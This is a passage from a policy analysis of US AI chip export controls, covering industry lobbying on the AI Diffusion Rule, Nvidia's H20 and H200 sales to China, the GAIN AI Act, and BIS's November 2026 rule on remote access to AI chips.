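ITI wrote again on January 7. Reports differ on who received the letter. Data Center Dynamics' *Tech trade bodies caution Biden against implementing AI chip gatekeeping rule* describes a warning to President Biden. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, says that ITI's president, Jason Oxman, addressed the letter to Raimondo. ITI gave the Global Times a copy, which suggests that the association also wanted an audience outside Washington.

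On January 13, the day BIS released the rule, the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC) and five other associations asked Biden to stop publishing last-minute regulations. Their letter, *Export Controls Rulemaking* (NFTC 2025), deals mainly with procedure and hardly mentions tiers or caps. The associations complained that BIS had not sought public comments or consulted companies and academics, and that the next administration would inherit any mistakes. BIS published its due diligence rule for chip factories three days later.

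These letters reliably show what each association wanted and when it said so, but not what its lobbyists told officials in private. They reveal the draft only where a writer copied from it, as Glueck did with the list of countries. On that limited evidence, a month of public pressure won more time but did not change the rule's structure.

### SIA's comments to the new administration

The Semiconductor Industry Association filed its comments on April 15, 2025, a month early, so that the Trump administration would have time to act before companies had to comply. It quoted a January White House fact sheet on AI that opposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". Oracle had also changed its language by February, when *America Last* (Glueck, 2025) attacked the rule under a title that reversed the president's slogan, "America First".

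SIA asked for a "significant rethink" and made seven specific complaints:

- **Country lists.** BIS should have used its existing country groups. SIA complained that more than twenty NATO allies, such as Poland and Czechia, had ended up in the middle tier. The correct number is 19, but the point stands.
- **Caps.** A single large cloud company could use up a country's whole allowance, and buyers would rush to apply early in order to block competitors. India and Luxembourg had the same cap. SIA also expected the system of approved operators to favor a few giant cloud companies over smaller ones.
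- **Double counting.** Chips cross several borders during manufacture, and BIS might count them against a cap each time. In SIA's example, chips with a real TPP of 0.9 million counted as 2.7 million. Under the separate due diligence rule, a factory might also lack the information it needed to calculate a chip's TPP at all.
- **The manufacturing exception.** ACM covered development, production and storage but not repair, maintenance or refurbishment. It also required records of transfers between companies in the same group.
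- **Small orders.** The limit would soon be out of date. Some SIA members' products had almost quadrupled in TPP over two years, and at that rate the allowance of 1,700 H100s would buy only about 425 chips of a newer generation.
- **Definitions.** BIS had given "ultimate consignee", the final recipient of a shipment, a new meaning that applied only to the small-order exception.
- **Distributors.** Sellers could not use the small-order exception through a distributor, even when the manufacturer knew the final customer.

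The first, fourth, sixth and seventh complaints identify defects that BIS could have fixed without giving up the caps. The argument about caps is the most important and mostly sound, though BIS had anticipated parts of it. Applicants had to submit a real purchase order, and licenses would generally expire after a year, which made hoarding harder. SIA also said the caps ignored one-for-one replacement of failed equipment, but BIS had written that broken chips would stop counting toward them. The double-counting example would apply only where the manufacturing exception was unavailable, since shipments under that exception did not count against a cap.

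SIA did not comment specifically on the control of model weights, which mattered more to AI developers than to chipmakers. It did point out that companies could use AI chips without physically possessing them, in ways that semiconductor companies could not control. This in effect directed officials' attention towards the cloud industry, although several large cloud companies design their own chips.

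Other industry requests also stopped short of abolition. In March, TechNet, an association of technology executives, sent its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) to Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary. The letter asked for a more permissive framework worked out with allies, clear security standards and more flexibility on small purchases. It also asked that BIS put the AIA and manufacturing exceptions into effect.

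In an April 30 letter, a group of House members encouraged Lutnick to withdraw the rule or fundamentally change its structure (Office of Rep. McCormick, 2025).

### Why BIS stopped enforcing it

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and replace it "in the future". According to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS would tell its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The same day, BIS discouraged the main alternative to American chips by warning companies that using advanced Chinese ones, including Huawei's Ascend line, risked violating US export controls.

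Industry had made much the same case to two administrations and got opposite results, which suggests that the change of administration was decisive, though it cannot be the whole explanation. The new administration kept and later tightened another late Biden rule, the due diligence rule, which BIS had published one day after the AI Diffusion Rule and which SIA had also criticized. That rule was meant to keep chips from reaching China, while the AI Diffusion Rule also restricted sales to friendly countries and so drew opposition abroad.

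Pressure from allied governments may also explain the May announcement. Morrison Foerster describes the announcement as coming amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, and Commerce cited the damage to relations with countries in the middle tier. The associations had predicted this damage in December. Officials may have heard the same objection from chip companies and foreign ministries, and neither the letters nor the announcement can show which persuaded them.

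Deals with the Gulf states are a third possible explanation for the rescission. Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, then visited Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All three were in the middle tier, where the ordinary cap of about 50,000 H100s through 2027 would have complicated any very large sale. Oracle had listed Saudi Arabia and the Emirates among the countries it thought the draft wrongly excluded. But the compliance deadline fell two days after the announcement, so the administration would have had to decide that week even if Trump had not been traveling.

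Industry pressure probably helped put the rule on the new administration's agenda and supplied the arguments against it. SIA's influence on the form of the decision is less clear. BIS did not adopt SIA's corrections one by one, and neither SIA nor TechNet had asked it to suspend the rule by press release and leave the text in place. The new administration also had its own reasons to drop a signature policy of its predecessor.

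BIS did not issue the promised replacement. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, the government said BIS would rescind "portions" of the rule and issue a simpler framework for exporting AI technology. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported that a final rule reached the White House budget office on February 26, 2026. BIS withdrew it about two weeks later, the same blog reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Lobbyists may have influenced the text or its withdrawal, but a rule withdrawn at this stage leaves no published version to compare with their requests.

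### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries

When BIS announced by press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters could reasonably wonder whether it had also suspended an older requirement. Since November 2023, they had needed a license to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the buyer was located. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips only, into the section that contained the new worldwide license requirement.

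Before 2025, Malaysia was not subject to a license requirement of its own, so a seller shipping to a Chinese company's subsidiary there needed a license only because of the buyer's parent. After May 2025, that requirement for the strongest chips was in a section that BIS had said it would not enforce. For weaker chips in 3A090.b, the old requirement had not moved and clearly still applied.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, 2026, stated that the license requirement had continued to apply because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule and non-enforcement covered only what that rule had added. "Until further notice", the guidance did not require legitimate data-center operators to stop using chips they already had. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* attributes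 the guidance to questions from industry.

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) gives it a more urgent origin, reporting that an anonymous memo called "The floodgates have quietly opened" had begun circulating in Washington two days earlier. Citing Bloomberg, it adds that officials then spent the week arguing over whether their own policy had left a gap, and whether companies had used that gap to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

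BIS has the better legal argument, because a press release cannot repeal a regulation and the requirement remained in the published text. But while BIS said in 2026 that its policy had suspended only "new compliance requirements", it was reported in 2025 that officials would not enforce the rule at all. A seller who relied on that broader version in 2025 had some basis for doing so.

NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says that the possible gap lasted almost a year and that the number of chips exported is unclear. Tech Times gives nearly 18 months, but just over 12 months separate the May 2025 announcement from the guidance. Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026), citing Reuters, calls the gap a "potential loophole" that "may have led" to exports. Shipping and licensing records could show how many chips were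 exported, but BIS generally keeps licensing data confidential.

None of these accounts suggests that a trade association sought the gap. It arose from the way BIS granted what industry wanted. A formal rescission would have had to deal with the older requirement, probably by moving it back to its original place. Without one, companies had to make what Pillsbury calls "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

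### What survived the rescission

BIS finally rescinded most of the rule on November 19, 2026, in a broader rule on remote access to AI chips. Morrison Foerster lists which provisions BIS removed and which it kept. The table compares these provisions with the objections from 2024 and 2025.

| Provision | Position of industry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide license requirement for the strongest chips | Oracle, Nvidia and SIA objected to its breadth | Removed; BIS restored the earlier country-based requirement and added five countries |
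| Three country tiers | SIA wanted BIS to use its existing groups | Removed; existing groups apply again |
| Caps on computing power per country | Oracle and the associations opposed them | Removed |
| Exceptions for trusted countries and small orders | TechNet wanted the first in force; SIA called the small-order limit outdated | Removed |
| Control on model weights | Oracle ridiculed it | Removed |
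| Manufacturing exception | SIA wanted it to cover repairs | Kept |
| Worldwide foreign direct product rule | SIA's filing did not address it | Kept |

BIS kept the manufacturing exception partly because it needed it to make its new controls workable. Malaysia and Singapore, which test and package many of the world's chips, are among the five countries that now need licenses, and without an exception ordinary production there could stall. Industry groups also wanted the exception. TechNet had asked for it in 2025, and SIA had wanted it widened.

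The foreign direct product rule is the more important provision still in effect. BIS now requires licenses for chips going to data centers anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. This requirement depends on US jurisdiction over foreign-made chips in every country.

The reasons for the 2026 rescission also differed from those for the 2025 suspension. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. In its press release, BIS attributed the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. By then, officials were trying to restrict Chinese access, and they kept the part of the Biden rule that helped. Chipmakers no longer face caps on sales to friendly countries, but BIS can now impose a license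 requirement on any country without first extending its authority over chips made abroad.

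## Lobbying disclosures and private access: AI chip sales to China

In January 2026 BIS made it easier to sell powerful AI chips to China. It published no draft and invited no comments afterwards, so there is no docket to compare with the final rule. Trade associations had wanted easier sales to China for years, but the reporting on this decision points mainly to one company, Nvidia, and its executives' contacts with President Trump and his officials. The evidence comes from lobbying disclosures, press accounts and the text of the rule.

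### What a lobbying report contains

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organizations that lobby the federal government to report every quarter. Each report lists the client, the issues and bills, the agencies and chambers of Congress contacted, the lobbyists' names and former government posts, and a single total for spending. ProPublica explains that filers round the total to the nearest $10,000 and that some wrongly include other spending, such as the cost of lobbying state governments.

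Lobbying filers report their total spending without dividing it by issue. In the first quarter of 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2026) reported spending $450,000 across nine areas, including export controls, immigration and chemical regulation. Outsiders cannot tell how much of it paid for work on chip exports.

Reports also leave out what the lobbyists said and which side they took. Nvidia's report for the last quarter of 2025, as reproduced by Quiver Quantitative, identifies one amendment to the annual defense bill only as "S.A. 3505". Searching for a bill by name can also mislead. For example, SIA's 2026 report lists two different bills called the MATCH Act, one on export controls and one on job training.

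Executives rarely appear in lobbying disclosures. The law treats an employee as a lobbyist only if lobbying makes up at least 20 percent of their work for the client over three months, so a company need not list a chief executive who discusses chip exports with the president over dinner. In its report for the quarter in which BIS changed the China policy, NVIDIA (2026) named five lobbyists, four of whom had worked in Congress or the executive branch. It did not name Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, or Tim Teter, its general counsel.

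Nvidia and SIA both calculate their spending under the tax code's definition of lobbying, which covers contact with White House staff, cabinet secretaries and their immediate deputies, but generally not with officials further down, such as the under secretary who runs BIS. Their reported totals may therefore also leave out what they spend on lobbying BIS itself.

### What Nvidia and its associations spent

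*Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, which campaigns against money in politics, dates Nvidia's return to federal lobbying to December 2022, two months after the first chip controls. Its totals for the company show little growth until 2025. For comparison, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) reported $500,000 in April 2025.

| Organization | Period | Reported spending |
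|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | December 2022 to December 2023 | About $600,000 |
| Nvidia | 2024 | $640,000 |
| Nvidia | 2025 | $4.95 million |
| Nvidia | First quarter of 2026 | $1.29 million |
| SIA | First quarter of 2025 | $500,000 |
| SIA | First quarter of 2026 | $450,000 |

By early 2026 Nvidia was spending nearly three times as much on lobbying as the association that represents it. Nvidia's spending peaked at about $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to the lobbying tracker Legis1, and then fell for two quarters.

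ITI lobbies on an even wider range of issues than SIA. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter covers 14 issue areas, from broadband to commercial space. Under trade, ITI still listed the AI Diffusion Rule a year after BIS stopped enforcing it, along with several bills on how BIS handles licenses. Those bills fit the interest in workable procedures that associations showed in the dockets.

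These sums are a poor guide to influence. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than five times as much as Nvidia, and by the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic alone was outspending Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Nvidia's spending was also tiny compared with the sales at stake. Companies tend to spend more when a rule threatens them, so a rise in spending before a favorable decision doesn't show that the spending caused it.

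On December 1, 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported a much larger figure. It said that Teter had helped run a nearly $10.5 million effort to preserve the industry's ability to sell to China, partly by helping to direct SIA's lobbying as a longtime member of its board. In *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, Pritchard (2026) could not trace $3.7 million of that total to any filing and found that Nvidia's own team had reported $4.97 million for 2025. If the total includes SIA's budget, it also counts money that SIA spent on immigration and taxes. Teter's reported role at SIA matters more than the sum because it suggests that a firm and its association do not always lobby separately.

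### The H20, April to August 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just outside the 2023 thresholds, with a total processing performance (TPP) of only about 2,370. But it gave the chip fast memory, which matters a great deal for running trained models for users.

In early April 2025, people in the chip industry expected the Trump administration to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang attended a $1 million-a-seat dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and the White House then dropped the plan, according to Michigan Public's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). But within days, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. Officials informed the company directly and published no rule, so other companies and the public had nothing to comment on. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion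 charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments, according to Game Industry Library's summary of a later company filing.

The license requirement that followed the dinner makes the dinner much weaker evidence of influence than is often claimed. If Huang did change the president's mind that week, the effect lasted only days.

In July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that H20 licenses would be granted. Huang had met Trump at the White House shortly before. But S&P Global notes that on July 2 the Commerce Department had also lifted license requirements on chip-design software, which other companies sell. Washington was then easing several controls as part of its trade talks with Beijing, and the H20 may have been one more concession. Huang's argument and the trade talks both favored approval, and the public record doesn't show how much each contributed.

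In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD accepted the same terms for a comparable chip. Democratic Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi called the deal a "dangerous misuse" of export controls, according to Legis1. The deal was legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids fees for license applications. The terms also gave the government a financial interest in approving sales it had blocked four months earlier on security grounds.

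The reversal earned Nvidia very little. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25 percent. The H200's TPP of about 15,800 matches the H100's, is nearly seven times the H20's, and is more than three times the level at which BIS had presumed denial since 2023. The H200 also has more and faster memory than the H100.

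BIS put the policy into effect five weeks later. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2026), officials review license applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials evidently set the TPP limit just above that of a product already on sale.

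To qualify for this review, an exporter must meet conditions that include:

- **Supply.** The exporter certifies that the sale will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips, and that it will not divert factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users.
- **Volume.** The total computing power of the product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch.
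- **Use.** The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and the buyer screens anyone who will use them remotely.
- **Security.** The exporter describes the buyer's physical security.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory based in the United States checks a sample of each shipment there before export.

The volume condition limits a company's total shipments of a chip to China to half the number it has shipped to American customers. A company that had shipped one million H200s to American customers could send up to 500,000 to China. The limit is therefore highest for the most popular chips, regardless of how much computing power they would add in China.

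BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. So a Chinese cloud company can get a case-by-case review for a data center in Shanghai, but not for one in Malaysia, where American officials could probably inspect it more easily. The new review covers only exports from the United States. Factories in Taiwan make these chips, so Nvidia has to bring them to the United States first, which allows the testing and lets the government collect money. The rule contains no revenue share. Instead, Trump had imposed a 25 percent tariff the day before on a narrow class of advanced chips entering the country, including the H200.

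In 2023 BIS responded to commenters on 78 topics, but it explained this policy in a few sentences about American leadership in AI and cited no evidence that sales to China would strengthen that leadership. President Trump's announcement is the best substitute for a draft. BIS added supply, volume and testing conditions to what he had described, so the regulations were stricter than the announcement, though the record doesn't show who asked for those conditions.

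The rule somewhat resembles two of SIA's old requests. Its list of certifications in effect explains how to overcome the presumption of denial, which the association had asked about in 2023. SIA had also asked BIS to treat competing products alike, and the new limits are based on performance and cover AMD's product along with Nvidia's. Both requests had been in the docket for at least two years, so the comments alone are unlikely to have moved BIS in 2026. CSET's *Nvidia's Campaign to Sell AI Chips to China Finally Pays Off* (2026), a notice of an article in WIRED, reflects the more common explanation, Huang's own lobbying.

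BIS expected only about 100 more license applications a year. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers, but that it had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow them to be imported. By then the Chinese government had become as important an obstacle to sales as the US government.

### The argument over selling to China

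Nvidia's commercial case for selling AI chips to China rests on revenue, which could reach $50 billion in a year, according to *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*, a press account from late 2025. SIA has argued since 2023 that such revenue pays for the research that keeps American chips ahead. Supporters of sales also argue on strategic grounds that Chinese developers who build their software for Nvidia's chips will find it hard to switch, while a ban gives Huawei and other Chinese suppliers a protected market in which to improve.

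Critics answer that the chips would help China's military and shrink the American lead in computing power. They also say the exporter bases its certifications largely on what Chinese buyers tell it. A buyer can also train a model for civilian customers and later let the military use it.

As in the dispute over the AI Diffusion Rule's caps, much depends on whether Chinese suppliers could replace American chips. As long as Chinese factories lack the best equipment and sell nearly everything they can make, each H200 adds to China's computing power. BIS assumes in its supply condition that advanced factory capacity is scarce even for American buyers, and it is scarcer in China. This scarcity supports the critics' case in the short run. The argument about dependence concerns the longer run, and it is weaker than it looks because the Chinese government has been pushing companies to buy domestic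 chips whether or not American ones are available.

### The GAIN AI Act

Congress was considering the opposite policy while Nvidia pressed the White House. The GAIN AI Act would have required Nvidia, AMD and other chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other arms-embargoed countries. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025. Unlike a BIS rule, the bill therefore has an earlier public text to compare with the final one.

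Supporters said the measure would relieve shortages at home and put American companies first in line, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025). The supporters included senators from both parties and some of Nvidia's customers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft backed the bill publicly and that Amazon's cloud division had told Senate staff it also supported the bill. Anthropic, which buys large amounts of computing power and favors strict controls on China, lobbied on the bill in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

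Nvidia campaigned against the chip export bill, which Republicans had proposed, and portrayed it as the work of "A.I. doomers", its term for people who fear AI. White House officials also urged members of Congress to reject it, according to the financial news site Parameter. On December 3, 2025, Huang discussed chip restrictions with Trump in Washington. The same day, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that negotiators had left the measure out of the final defense bill. Trump announced the H200 decision five days later.

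White House opposition is probably the most direct reason for the omission, because congressional leaders seldom put a provision in a must-pass bill when the president's staff are fighting it. Nvidia may well have shaped that opposition. But the administration was preparing to allow H200 sales, so it had its own reason to resist a law that limited them. Calling the outcome a lobbying win for Nvidia therefore credits the company with something the White House may have wanted anyway.

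The bill's supporters recovered something in the January rule. Its supply condition adopts the bill's central idea, that exports to China should not make American buyers wait. Nvidia, which had defeated the bill, had to accept this condition to sell the H200. The condition is weaker than a statute because the exporter certifies its own compliance and BIS can drop the condition as quickly as it added it.

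Lawmakers introduced or kept pursuing several related bills in the months that followed. The table shows which of these bills SIA and Nvidia listed in their lobbying disclosures for the first quarter of 2026, and which ones ITI listed for the second quarter. A listing shows interest in a bill, which may be support or opposition.

| Bill | What it would do | SIA | Nvidia | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
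| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority | Yes | No | No |
| SAFE Chips Act | Restrict advanced chip exports to China for 30 months | Yes | No | No |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review and block chip sales, as it can arms sales | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chip Security Act | Require ways to verify where exported chips are | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match US controls on chipmaking equipment | Yes | No | Yes |

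The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, days after BIS issued its rule. That bill, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act were evidently still pending in July, when ITI listed them by bill number but listed an enacted tax law by its public law number. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Nvidia and ITI both reported lobbying on the fiscal year 2027 defense bill. Sponsors of the GAIN AI Act had tried to pass it through a defense bill in 2025.

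### Who gets the meeting

An association can take a firm position when its members want the same thing, as they did on the AI Diffusion Rule. But the GAIN AI Act set chip sellers against chip buyers. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all belong to ITI, which would have struggled to lobby hard for one of them without offending the others. SIA has a milder version of this problem, because many of its members sell no chips that 3A090 controls and had little to gain from the H200 decision. In such cases, a firm with a lot at stake has good reason to lobby on its own.

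Nvidia's *Public Policy Engagement* (2025) allows for such disagreement. It lists SIA, ITI and TechNet among the company's associations and states that membership, even on an association's board, does not mean that Nvidia agrees with the association's positions. Nvidia's government relations and legal staff, including the general counsel, must approve before anyone lobbies a government or commits the company to joining an association. So Teter, whom CBS described as helping to direct SIA's lobbying, also had a say in Nvidia's. A shareholder proposal on the website of ICCR, a coalition of investors, asked Nvidia to disclose more, noting that Intel, Qualcomm and others already report how much of their association payments goes to lobbying.

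Nvidia had far more access to officials than SIA could get through its filings. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, notes that Trump chose Huang for his council of science and technology advisers. CBS's sources said that Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips*, Lutnick was friendly with Huang and had previously led an investment bank that held about $1.2 billion in Nvidia stock. These accounts are better evidence that Nvidia had contact with officials than that the contact had an effect. Much of the testimony is anonymous, it came out after Nvidia had fallen from favor, and frequent calls between a large exporter and the department that licenses its exports would be normal to some degree.

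More serious allegations concern enforcement. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports insiders' claims that Lutnick and his deputies impeded investigations into chip smuggling and that some investigators took their cases to the FBI. If they are right, a comparison of rule texts would miss the change, because the rules would stay the same while officials enforced them less. Teter testified to Congress behind closed doors on December 2, 2026, according to Bowell's *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push*, and Lutnick is due to testify on December 17.

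Access that depends on one person can also end abruptly. Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, and chief financial officer Colette Kress became interim chief executive, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). The remote access rule followed a week later.

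## Remote access to AI chips: a gap raised in comments and closed in 2026

A comment on the October 2022 chip rule described a gap that BIS did not close until November 2026. According to Topic 46 of the 2023 preamble, the commenter pointed out that a Chinese company could use a controlled chip without importing it, by renting computing power from a data center abroad and sending its work over the internet. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering how to regulate such services. In its closing questions to the public, it asked how a cloud provider could tell that a customer was training a large AI model.

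The gap existed because BIS had interpreted the EAR as not covering the sale of computing capacity over a network. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company that had lawfully bought Nvidia chips could therefore rent a Chinese AI developer remote access to them, although it would have needed a license to send the developer the chips.

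Renting advanced chips became more attractive after November 2023, when exporters first needed a license to sell them to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A subsidiary in Malaysia that could not buy a server could still rent one from a local operator.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

BIS first tried to regulate rented computing power in January 2024, when it proposed a rule for American companies that sell infrastructure as a service, meaning computing power and storage on which customers run their own software. Unlike the chip rules, this one had an ordinary draft stage, with three months for comments.

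Under the draft, providers would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer's transaction could result in training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Secretary could then restrict accounts held by particular customers or in particular countries. BIS drew its authority from two executive orders, signed by President Trump in January 2021 and President Biden in October 2023. The duty to report training runs came from the Biden order, which also set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations.

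The software association SIIA had already made its encryption argument against a reporting duty in its answers to BIS's 2023 questions. Cloud companies and their associations also objected that identity checks would burden ordinary foreign customers and push them towards competitors the rule would not cover.

The encryption argument is only partly convincing. A provider may be unable to read a customer's data, but it knows how many chips the customer rents, for how long and how they are connected, because it bills for them. That is enough to apply a threshold based on computing power, as BIS eventually did.

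The argument about competitors was stronger. The draft covered American providers and their resellers, so an independent Malaysian operator renting chips to a Chinese company would have had no duties under it. The draft would have given Washington more information about American clouds but left open much of the gap the commenter had described.

BIS had not issued a final version when Trump revoked the Biden order on January 20, 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty. The customer checks rested mainly on Trump's own 2021 order, so his administration could have continued with them. The industry's objections may have slowed the proposal during 2024, but the change of president is enough to explain the loss of the AI provisions.

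### A bill, a warning and a dropped draft

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to control access to American technology over a network, including through cloud services. The House passed it in September 2024, but the Senate did not act before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version in January 2026.

BIS eased direct chip sales to China in the same week, while Congress moved to tighten cloud access. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the data-center contractor Introl, pointed out the contrast to customers. For the chips it let into China, the January rule required applicants to give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and other embargoed countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. BIS required no such list for the same chips in a Malaysian data center serving Chinese customers.

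Two earlier measures had covered part of the problem. The AI Diffusion Rule limited renting to outsiders, but BIS stopped enforcing it in May 2025. On the day it announced this, BIS also warned that exporters might need a license if they knew that a foreign cloud provider would train models for Chinese companies and that the models would serve weapons or military-intelligence purposes. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

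In early 2026, the administration drafted and then withdrew a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. The draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Even close allies would have had to invest in American data centers to buy large quantities, according to Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026). Both articles describe conditions on buying chips, not renting them.

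The Commerce Department gave no reason for the withdrawal. In Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, an official says the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft".

### How the November 2026 rule works

The November rule regulates the chips behind a cloud service but does not treat the service itself as an export. This let BIS act under the 2018 export control statute without waiting for the Remote Access Security Act. According to Wiley, the rule narrows but does not entirely reverse BIS's old position on cloud computing.

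The main control applies in four steps, based on the text from BIS and the summary by Morrison Foerster:

1. The item must fall under ECCN 3A090 or 4A090, or be a related ".z" item or associated software or technology. High-bandwidth memory sold on its own is outside the control.
2. Someone must export the item, reexport it or transfer it within a foreign country. A transfer can be a change in how the owner uses the chip, so a data center may need a license to take on a new customer even if no hardware moves.
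3. That person must know that a data center will use the item to give "significant" computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company that is based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau or has its ultimate parent there. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability.
4. The computing power must exceed a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million.

If all four conditions hold, the operator or seller needs a license, and BIS will review applications case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial that applies when a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys the strongest chips. BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considered them less of a security threat.

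Sellers cannot avoid the control by building the chips into foreign-made equipment. The EAR's de minimis provisions usually exempt foreign goods with only a small share of American content from US jurisdiction, but Morrison Foerster notes that companies cannot rely on those provisions when they know of a prohibited use.

The table shows how the treatment of a Chinese AI developer changed, assuming it uses the strongest chips for something other than a recommender system.

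| How the developer gets computing power | Before November 19, 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Its Malaysian subsidiary buys chips | License, with a presumption of denial | Same |
| It rents more than the threshold from a Malaysian operator | Generally no license for the rental | License, reviewed case by case |
| It rents less than the threshold from a Malaysian operator | Generally no license for the rental | Generally none for the rental, but the operator needs one to import the chips |
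| It rents chips in the United States | No license | Apparently no license under this rule |

The last row follows from the rule's focus on exports and transfers abroad. A chip in an American data center has not left the country, and BIS describes the restriction as applying to overseas data centers. The 2024 proposal would have required American providers to identify such customers. The Remote Access Security Act could close this remaining gap by letting BIS control the access itself.

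### What counts as "significant" computing power

The threshold looks large only because TPP is a small unit. Measured in Nvidia's H100s, the new threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, introduced in 2025, has a TPP of up to about 60,000, so 200 of them reach it. They would fit in three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

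BIS says it wants to keep companies in embargoed countries from using American chips to train advanced models, and a cluster of 12 million TPP is small for training such models. At 16 bits per operation, it would perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Running continuously, it would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Biden order.

Comparing the threshold with what Chinese developers have done makes it easier to defend. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which has the same TPP as the H100. With 760 such chips, the run would take about five months. A tenant just under the threshold could therefore still train a model that is capable by 2024 standards, though slowly.

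Companies can find a higher number in BIS's own recent rules. The AI Diffusion Rule had an exception for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, more than twice the new threshold. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes such amounts as posing no significant national security risk. The comparison is imperfect because companies based in China could never use the exception, and BIS was assessing a different kind of buyer.

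BIS's rule also adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Otherwise, an operator could split one large customer among several buildings. But cloud companies normally share work between sites, so much of their network may count as a single site.

It is also unclear whether operators must count their customers' computing power together. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 80 H100s from one operator, each is far below the threshold, but together they exceed it. The preamble refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes an aggregate limit on access for "companies". An operator with many small Chinese customers would want this settled first.

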